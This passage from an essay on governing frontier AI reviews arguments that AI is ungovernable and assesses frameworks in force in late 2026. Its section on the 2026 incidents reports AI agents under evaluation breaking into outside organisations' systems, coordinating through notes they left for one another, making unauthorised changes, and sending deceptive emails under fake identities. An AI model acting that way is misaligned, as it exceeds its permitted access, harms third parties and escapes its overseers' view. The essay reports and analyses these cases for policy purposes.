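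But evidence won't be enough if most of the damage falls on other people, because L includes only the developer's own losses. A company might rationally skip safeguards at L = 40 even if the rest of the world would lose a thousand times as much.

A framework can close this gap by adding a penalty. At L = 40, the gain from skipping safeguards is only 6, so an expected penalty above 6 would make taking care the better choice. Even a developer that would lose nothing in a disaster gains only 14. The penalty has to outweigh the extra gain from carelessness, which is much smaller than the prize. As with fines under the AI Act, this works only if overseers can detect the breach and the prize is small enough for a court to collect a matching penalty. Competition therefore makes governance difficult because it weakens enforcement and the incentives to join, but a framework that changed the pay-offs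 would change the result.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the race model, has made a more pessimistic argument that doesn't depend on competition. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and a large industrial effort, but in one of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", physics allows anyone to make one from common materials.

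The blog post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's claim that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a catastrophic weapon. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his typology, Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

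Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such discoveries would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. This supports the claim that no acceptable solution exists only if we add that people could not tolerate the policing, which is at least plausible. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a monitoring device while officials watch for signs of danger, though he seems to intend this as an extreme illustration more than a policy.

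Ordinary policing would not be enough if anyone could follow the recipe. If one person in a million wanted to, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. But if the recipe required equipment that only 10,000 people could use, and they were no more malicious than anyone else, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01 before the police did anything. The need for mass surveillance therefore depends on how cheap and easy the dangerous technology is to use.

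How dangerous a discovery is also depends on the available defences. Nielsen points out that a germ that would ruin one population may be harmless to another with enough immunity, and that it matters whether people invent a weapon or its countermeasure first. He accepts that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which no defence could stop. Suppressing the research that leads to them might then be the only protection.

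Nielsen counters this worry with a long historical trend. Over the past four centuries science has greatly increased the power of individuals, yet violence between people has declined and life has become safer in most respects. He thinks the usual explanation is that better norms and institutions have more than made up for the added danger. This trend is good evidence that societies can adapt to dangerous inventions, but weaker evidence about a single exceptional one, because a long run of inventions without catastrophe doesn't prove that no future invention will cause one.

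Governing frontier AI does not yet require surveillance of the whole population, because inspectors could concentrate on the few large sites where companies train the most capable models. If training became cheap enough for small groups, surveillance would have to spread. That would threaten the framework's legitimacy and give enormous power to whoever ran it, and it might turn some of the people being monitored against the system. If a technology would devastate civilization by default, no defence works against it, and nobody can restrict its ingredients, people might have to choose between devastation and a police state. There would then be no tolerable solution for that technology, but nobody has shown that all three conditions hold for AI.

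### The accountability horizon

A more recent group of arguments concerns what happens after people have handed decisions to AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove mathematically that in some groups of people and AI agents, nobody can properly allocate responsibility. They assume that any legitimate allocation follows four rules:

- People or AI agents bear responsibility only if their actions affected the outcome.
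- Their share of responsibility can't exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one of them bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The proof concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. In one example, a doctor reviews an AI system's advice and feeds the diagnosis back into the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in the loop, and they argue that no member of the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.

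If the smallest such loop has n members, and nobody outside it affected the outcome, the shares can add up to at most n × (1 − Λ). They must add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. In a hypothetical trading system with a loop of three and a Λ of 0.62, the agents have just enough foresight for all the responsibility to be allocated (3 × 0.38 = 1.14). If they become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.70, the total falls to 0.90, and nobody can bear the last 10% of the responsibility.

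The theorem applies only where there is a loop. If officials review an AI system's work and the system doesn't adapt to their responses while they decide, the theorem sets no limit on its autonomy. Designers can also restore accountability by making the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe what follows from giving up one of the other assumptions. An institution willing to leave some responsibility unallocated can accept more autonomous systems. If it requires the shares of responsibility to total only 50%, the limit for a loop of three rises to about 0.83. It could also appoint a person to answer for the system whether or not that person caused or foresaw the harm. If it holds the group responsible as a whole, the impossibility no longer follows.

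Courts already do some of these things. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause, and several defendants can each be liable for all of an injury they caused together. The rule on foresight is much stricter than ordinary law. A driver who jumps a red light may have only a 1% chance of killing someone. If a pedestrian dies, the rule would limit the driver's responsibility to 1%, and it might be impossible to allocate the rest even though no AI was involved.

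The proof also has a doubtful step. The claimed limit on foresight falls to zero when the AI agents are fully autonomous, yet a person who knows nothing about the agents can still give a probability of 50% to an outcome that happens half the time. The experiments on 3,000 simulated groups don't resolve this, because they apply the same formulas. Tibebu and Shemtaga present the experiments only as a check on the model's internal consistency and say that nobody has yet measured these quantities in real systems.

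Even a flawless proof of the theorem would not show that AI is ungovernable, because a regulator can test a system, limit its use or order a company to switch it off without first dividing the blame for an accident. The theorem is best read as a warning about frameworks that rely on finding one guilty person afterwards.

### Overseers who cannot follow the reasoning

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) details his broader argument that governance depends on comparable minds. If holding an authority to account requires people to judge its performance for themselves, and no human could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, then people couldn't hold a superintelligence to account.

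Rost considers a superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He generously assumes that the system tries to do its job, that its mandate expires unless people renew it, and that human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve it. He then compares it with existing authorities, where other checks can make up for a weak one. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, for example, but politicians can still question its governors and eventually replace them. With a superintelligence, he argues, several checks would fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge what it is doing.

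He finds structural failures on four of the six requirements he sets for a governing authority. Better design might fix two of them. Independent reviewers could stop the system's mandate from expanding, and several AI systems could check each other so that a single fault would not be disastrous. He thinks the other two need new political theory. Citizens could not assess the system's justifications and would have no effective way to contest its decisions, even if it treated them well.

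Much of this argument depends on whether a superintelligence's reasoning would be beyond human understanding or merely hidden. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. Its developer kept the method secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it only with warnings about its limits. People could have understood the method if the company had disclosed it. If a superintelligence's reasoning were hidden in this way, better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the problem, and Rost accepts that he would then have to reclassify the failure of public justification as a technical one.

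The premise about judging performance is also open to challenge. Patients can judge a surgeon by how many of the surgeon's patients survive, even if they can't follow everything the surgeon knows. Rost replies that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it, and that its actions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise. This objection is serious when the task is to manage an economy, but less so when results are easy to check. Rost himself suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess it by its outcomes.

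If his assumptions hold, he has a strong case that humans could not keep meaningful control over a superintelligent authority by the means political theory now offers. But his conclusion is about an authority that already exists. It gives people a reason not to create one, which they can act on only if they still have a choice.

### Is advanced AI inevitable?

Technological determinists doubt that there is such a choice. The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued that technique, by which he meant any rational and systematic method as well as machines, had become independent of human control. In *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* (edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022), the philosopher Mathias Risse illustrates this view with automation. For Ellul, industry and armies automated because they could, not because of economic or political decisions. If he is right, developers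 will build whatever AI is possible, and politicians can only adapt to it.

Ellul's premise is hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a technology people adopted was inevitable. The technologies that people restricted are better evidence. Many countries have banned human cloning, and states have given up CFCs. A determinist could answer that substitutes made CFCs unnecessary and that cloning promised little military or commercial advantage. That answer is reasonable, but if it is right, incentives decide whether a technology is restricted, and people can change incentives.

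Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, offered a more careful account of how technology limits political choice. Some technologies can support very different patterns of power, depending on their design. Roads, for example, can connect poor districts to jobs or cut them off. Other technologies are closely tied to one pattern, as atomic energy is to the scientific, industrial and military elites needed to run and protect it. Risse places AI in the first group. This seems too optimistic for frontier training, because its cost already concentrates power in a few companies. But even if a technology needs an elite, that need does not determine what the elite may do or who supervises it.

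Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, rejects the claim that AI is inevitable. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she said that AI is unlike the weather, which people can only prepare for, because a small group of people deliberately chooses how to build it and could choose not to build it at all. She also thinks that AI companies' leaders have an interest in making AI seem inevitable, because people who believe it is don't try to change anything. She may well be right about their motives, but AI could still be inevitable.

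Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks one could probably list fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, who could slow AI development if they agreed to. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI development is an impersonal force, but weaker evidence that an agreement is likely. The people on the list would still face pressure to compete, and Irving says the company heads are interested only in steps that others take too. A chief executive who slowed down alone might also be replaced by someone more willing to continue. The list will grow if training becomes cheaper.

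Believing that the race is inevitable can make it worse. In the two-developer example, care was worthwhile at high values of L because it reduced the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that a developer believes its rival will certainly skip safeguards and that the chance of disaster will be 40% whether or not it is careful itself. If it is careful, it expects 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4L = 12 − 0.4L. If it skips safeguards, it expects 30 − 0.4L. Skipping is better by 18 however terrible the disaster would be. Two developers who both thought this way would produce the reckless race each expected, even if both would have preferred to be careful.

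### Impossibility and difficulty

None of these arguments shows that people cannot govern the companies now building frontier AI. Collingridge's dilemma and the race show why governing them is difficult and expensive. Determinism doesn't show even that much, although widespread belief in it could do real damage.

The stronger claims are all conditional. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, no society could be both free and safe if a ruinous technology were cheap, easy and impossible to defend against. The accountability theorem, if someone repairs its proof, would rule out one way of allocating blame in some highly autonomous systems. Rost's argument comes closest to a general impossibility, but it applies only to a superintelligence whose reasoning humans can't follow or check. These conditions are all easier to prevent than to cope with afterwards, so governments have a reason to act while only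 a few large, visible companies are training frontier models.

Every framework could still fail in practice because governing AI is so difficult. The essay in Just Security suggests that governments may not cooperate seriously until a crisis forces them to, and notes that states negotiated the IAEA while people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Waiting for a crisis is tolerable only if the first AI disaster is small enough for governments to learn from it.

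## The frameworks in force in December 2026, put to the tests

The United States, where most frontier AI developers are based, has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Developers there work under policies they wrote themselves, a voluntary accord and a voluntary model review arranged by the White House, and a few state laws. Companies that sell in Europe must also comply with the EU's AI Act. Governments discuss AI with each other, but no treaty limits what anyone may build.

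### Company safety policies

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy made up of conditional commitments, which are promises to take a specific step, such as stopping, if a specified sign of danger appears. Each company names capabilities it would consider dangerous, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, then tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. The company also judges its own compliance. A breach carries no fine, though employees may leave and journalists may report it.

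Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known example because, from 2023, it committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. A rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

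The revised promise applies at the wrong time. Anthropic has kept its promise to pause for when it has a long lead and would lose little by pausing, but dropped it for close races, when it would lose much more. Close races are the case that matters for credibility. There is a serious argument for the change, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, leaving the world no safer. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because the company could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

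Company policies do well on speed, because a developer can revise its rules in weeks, though it can weaken them just as quickly. They do badly on most of the other tests. They bind only the companies that write them, and outsiders see only what the company lets them, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 after their agents misbehaved, so developers do sometimes accept delays voluntarily, but both companies decided for themselves when to start again.

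### How well developers kept earlier promises

Of the voluntary commitments AI companies have made to governments, those President Biden obtained from leading companies in July 2023 have the longest record. Among other things, they covered testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. More companies joined later.

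*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure compliance. It turns the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scores 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged only about 54%.

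These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would still get zero. Compliance may therefore be better than the scores suggest, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

Earlier reporting had found similarly mixed results. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written in November 2024, cites an MIT Technology Review investigation that found companies had made progress on cybersecurity and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) but had done less to report publicly what their systems could do. FedScoop also asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under the next president, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

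Neither source can establish that the pledges caused the good behaviour. A company has its own reasons to test a product and protect it from thieves, and FedScoop notes that the companies might have done these things without the White House. The record is consistent with companies keeping the promises that suited them, and it gives little reason to expect them to keep a promise if that meant losing the lead.

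### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title is misleading. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The text describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not enter outside systems in unintended ways.
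- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certificate of compliance. On enforcement, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies have their futures at stake and will be "policing each other".

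The wording is weak even for a voluntary document. The accord's signatories say that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove a breach. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord uses the firmer "will" only in a promise to hold regular meetings on standards.

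That is slightly unfair to the accord. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". A signatory that hired no auditor would plainly have broken its word, though one that hired a weak auditor would not.

On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor. The companies will also announce by then a roadmap and timetable for the technical controls that monitor their models, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. CNA reports that each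 company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement, because an outsider can at least check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But the order is odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably apply. The roadmap due in December is a plan for controls, so a company could meet every deadline before the controls were working.

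Much will depend on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit, and still receive a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but she is right about these omissions. The accord also sends the auditor's findings to the company's board, with no duty to show them to the government or the public.

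Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, credits the companies with agreeing to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. But the accord's text mentions only assessments by an auditor or evaluator. Separately from the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators.

The accord may also change little. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter, every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The same companies had asked in September for stronger measures, including the coordinated slowdown Amodei proposed. If the newsletter is right, the 308-word accord mostly records what its signatories were already doing. Any gain is most likely at the companies with the weakest existing arrangements.

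The government also has a stake in what its inspections find. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. An official with that job may be reluctant to report that an American company should slow down.

### The unpublished model review

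In August 2026, the White House had already arranged a separate scheme that lets developers give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. It grew out of an executive order from the start of June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the scheme, but the administration does not plan to publish it.

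Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the review covers closed models that are state of the art and present national-security risks, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. Developers hand over models that are nearly ready for release. While officials examine a model, the company's employees would apparently have only limited access to it. This limit is valuable because many proposals ignore what companies do with unreleased models.

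The review is stronger than the accord on observation, because government staff would examine the model themselves. Its coverage is worse, because it appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Developers can also decline to take part. The review's secrecy damages its legitimacy too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints may be right, because companies might feel obliged to take part in a review whose requirements the public has no way to know.

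### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

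New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with these transparency laws.

The California law usefully makes a company's published promises enforceable. But a developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid punishment for breaking a promise by withdrawing the promise first. The law would therefore have allowed a change like Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause.

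The fines are also small. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, $1 million is about 13 minutes of sales. If the chance of a penalty is 30%, as in the earlier calculation of when a fine deters, the expected cost is about four minutes of sales. A court case would also bring bad publicity and might uncover embarrassing documents, so the total deterrent is larger than the fine, but it is still tiny compared with the value of releasing a leading model a month early.

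Developers can't opt out of state laws, and elected legislators have passed them, but the federal government may remove them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how federal pressure works even before a judge rules. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version had lost many important safety and testing requirements.

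Congress could settle the matter. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

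Industry has a fair complaint about differences between state laws. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, says that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Small companies suffer most from such conflicts. The complaint is weaker for frontier safety laws, because these apply to a handful of very large companies, and a developer that has written one safety framework can reuse most of it in another state.

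### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect public health, security or society as a whole. Developers of these models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

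On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest fine is about 1,200 times the California maximum for a single violation. Withdrawing a model from a market of about 450 million people could cost the company even more.

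No other framework now in force gives an official both the right to inspect a frontier model and the power to take it off the market. But the powers are only four months old, and a regulator's willingness to use them against a powerful American company matters as much as the framework's text.

Coverage is good but has two gaps. One is the compute threshold. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rates Barnett cites, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would drop below the European threshold in about seven months to two years. The Commission can designate smaller models and amend the threshold, but only if it notices that this is needed.

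The more serious gap is that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption makes less sense for an agent that can break into other companies' computers during a test than for a faulty chatbot, which can't hurt customers before it is sold.

The Act is slow. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before general-purpose models were an important part of the subject, and could not enforce the rules for them until more than five years later. Legislators have also deferred the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, but left the powers over general-purpose models in place. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* sets this deferral beside Washington's preference for voluntary measures and rapid adoption.

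*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that faster legislation would not solve. Regulators usually assume that a company can foresee the risks of its activity, control them and explain any failure afterwards. An AI agent chooses its own means to a goal, so a company that uses one may be unable to do any of these things. Knowledge of the risks is also divided, because the developer knows the model's weaknesses while its customers know how they will use it. Reed and his students argue that supervision after the event is therefore ineffective, and that regulators need to oversee the whole supply chain more actively. Microsoft, which sells AI services, paid for the research, but the conclusion does not appear to favour the company, since it would bring suppliers like Microsoft under closer regulation.

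### The US–China dialogue and the United Nations

The United States and China have the beginnings of an arrangement. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable if an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network and Beijing has to decide whether it is under attack. But it doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other.

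The United Nations has more members but no more power. In the summer of 2026 it invited all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An independent scientific panel, set up to assess the evidence on AI, supplied its first report. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The panel can tell governments what is known but can't inspect laboratories, and the dialogue can't make binding rules. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

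Like the Biological Weapons Convention, these bodies have broad membership and no inspectors, but they don't yet have the convention's prohibition. They may still help bring about something stronger. Governments that share an account of the risks will find it easier to negotiate, and the diplomats who run an incident channel will already know each other.

### The 2026 incidents as a trial

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that were being tested entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. These incidents were an unplanned test of governance.

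OpenAI's case is the best documented. In early May, agents that were struggling to complete security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Two OpenAI researchers, whose account Nolan relays, described how this grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared their progress and divided up the work. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

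So the victim announced the break-in four days before the developer knew it was responsible. About eleven weeks had passed since the agents started leaving notes. No regulator played a part in the discovery.

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty evaluations, the earliest in April, and in September it reported a fourth case. Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and made unauthorised changes after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. The contractor, Irregular, stressed that the test was badly configured and that the model had not escaped from a secure one. That distinction matters for deciding what to repair, but the other company's systems were altered either way.

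A capable government body also failed to contain models it was studying. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included deceptive emails and fake identities. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the count is a poor guide to how these models behave in ordinary use. The institute is now building real-time monitoring.

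Sanger notes that nearly all the known cases came to light after the fact. The failure to detect them sooner began inside the companies, and regulators who rely on developers to report incidents cannot learn of them before the developers do. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, the developer learned this a week after the attack had ended.

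The existing laws also fitted the incidents badly. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody may not qualify. The Commission's powers began three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. The federal review accepts models that are almost ready for release, so it would probably have come too late to catch agents misbehaving in earlier tests.

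AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is examining how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained their agents and what they disclosed. The agency planned to demand documents, compel executives to testify and question METR, which had examined several of the incidents. Democrats in Congress also intend to investigate, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects. Investigations can burden companies, but they deter far less than prompt and predictable penalties would.

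Under the voluntary system, three rival companies admitted to embarrassing failures, and OpenAI let METR investigate and publish its findings. This was better than secrecy. But a company has an obvious reason to disclose a failure once a victim has gone public or a competitor has admitted the same mistake, and no one outside the companies can tell how many incidents remain undisclosed.

### The case for voluntary rules

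Supporters of the accord have a better case than its wording suggests. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that other questions remain open. National Law Review argues that developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, and that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. Independent audits would let developers change their safeguards while somebody other than their management checked them.

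The point about speed is partly right. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, whereas more than five years passed between the proposal of the AI Act and the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told the panel that Keith reported on, though he was arguing against a federal law that would stop states from acting for that long.

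Trump mainly argues that the United States can't allow China to take the lead, and he dismisses the idea that AI could take over. If strict rules slowed American developers while Chinese ones continued, the world might end up with less careful companies at the frontier. This argument has some force against a long pause for American companies alone, but much less against a duty to report incidents or admit an auditor, which would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

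Brookings, a think tank in Washington, has published the most sustained criticism. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He argues more generally, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, that "power does not regulate itself" and that democratic institutions should write the rules. Google, Amazon and Meta all give money to Brookings, so the criticism is unlikely to be an attempt to please its donors.

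When AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared system for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised them to accept, provided that governments and civil society took part and someone could enforce the standards. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. This seems the right answer to the arguments from speed and expertise, which justify letting specialists draft and revise the technical standards but don't justify leaving companies free to ignore them.

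Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. The administration followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Some developers agree in principle. OpenAI argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) that democratic processes should decide how to govern frontier AI, and proposed building federal rules on existing state laws.

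Making the accord compulsory also carries a risk. Its text acknowledges that the four layers may one day become law. AI Central suspects that the signatories would then have written rules that suit large companies and that smaller rivals could barely afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns who should have to comply. A legislature could exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold, and still bind the six companies that signed.

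### The results, test by test

The AI Act comes closest to a credible framework, because it alone combines a right to inspect with a penalty large enough to matter to a large developer. Its main faults are that it is slow and has limited reach before release. The American arrangements are quicker, but a developer can avoid the federal ones at will and could pay the state fines with a few minutes' revenue. The international bodies place no binding obligations on their members. Legitimacy is the hardest to judge, but in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of American voters in November called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That makes it doubtful that the public will leave governance to the companies for long.

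| Framework | Coverage | Observation | Enforcement | Incentives to join and stay | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Only companies that write one | Mostly the company itself | Reputation only | Easy to adopt and easy to weaken | Very fast, in both directions | Weak, with no public say |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Auditors chosen by the companies, reporting to their boards | No legal penalty | Cheap to join and to leave | Fast, with first deadlines after three months | Limited: presidential backing but no legislation |
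| Federal model review | Closed models that developers submit | Officials examine the model for up to 30 days | No known penalty for staying out | Voluntary, though government approval may help sales | Fast | Weak, because the rules are secret |
| State laws | Large developers active in the state | Published frameworks and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million to $3 million per violation | Compulsory, but Washington may override them | Moderate | Strong, though industry wants one national rule |
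| EU AI Act | Developers that sell in the EU, with little reach before release | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and withdrawal from the market | Compulsory for access to the EU market | Slow | Strong within the EU |
| US–China dialogue and UN bodies | Many governments, but no direct hold on developers | No inspections | None | Easy to join because they require little | Slow | Broad for the UN, narrow for the two-country dialogue |

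## What stronger frameworks would require

Several proposals would go further than the frameworks in force. The mildest would require an act of Congress, while the most severe would require the United States and China to jointly halt the advance of AI and make everyone else comply.

### Testing with the power to block

The mildest proposal is Amodei's aviation-style plan of June 2026, under which outsiders would test the largest models and the government could block or reverse their release. The testers could be officials or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. A president could use the power over releases to punish a company he disliked, so Amodei would limit it to the four dangers he lists and add safeguards against political favouritism.

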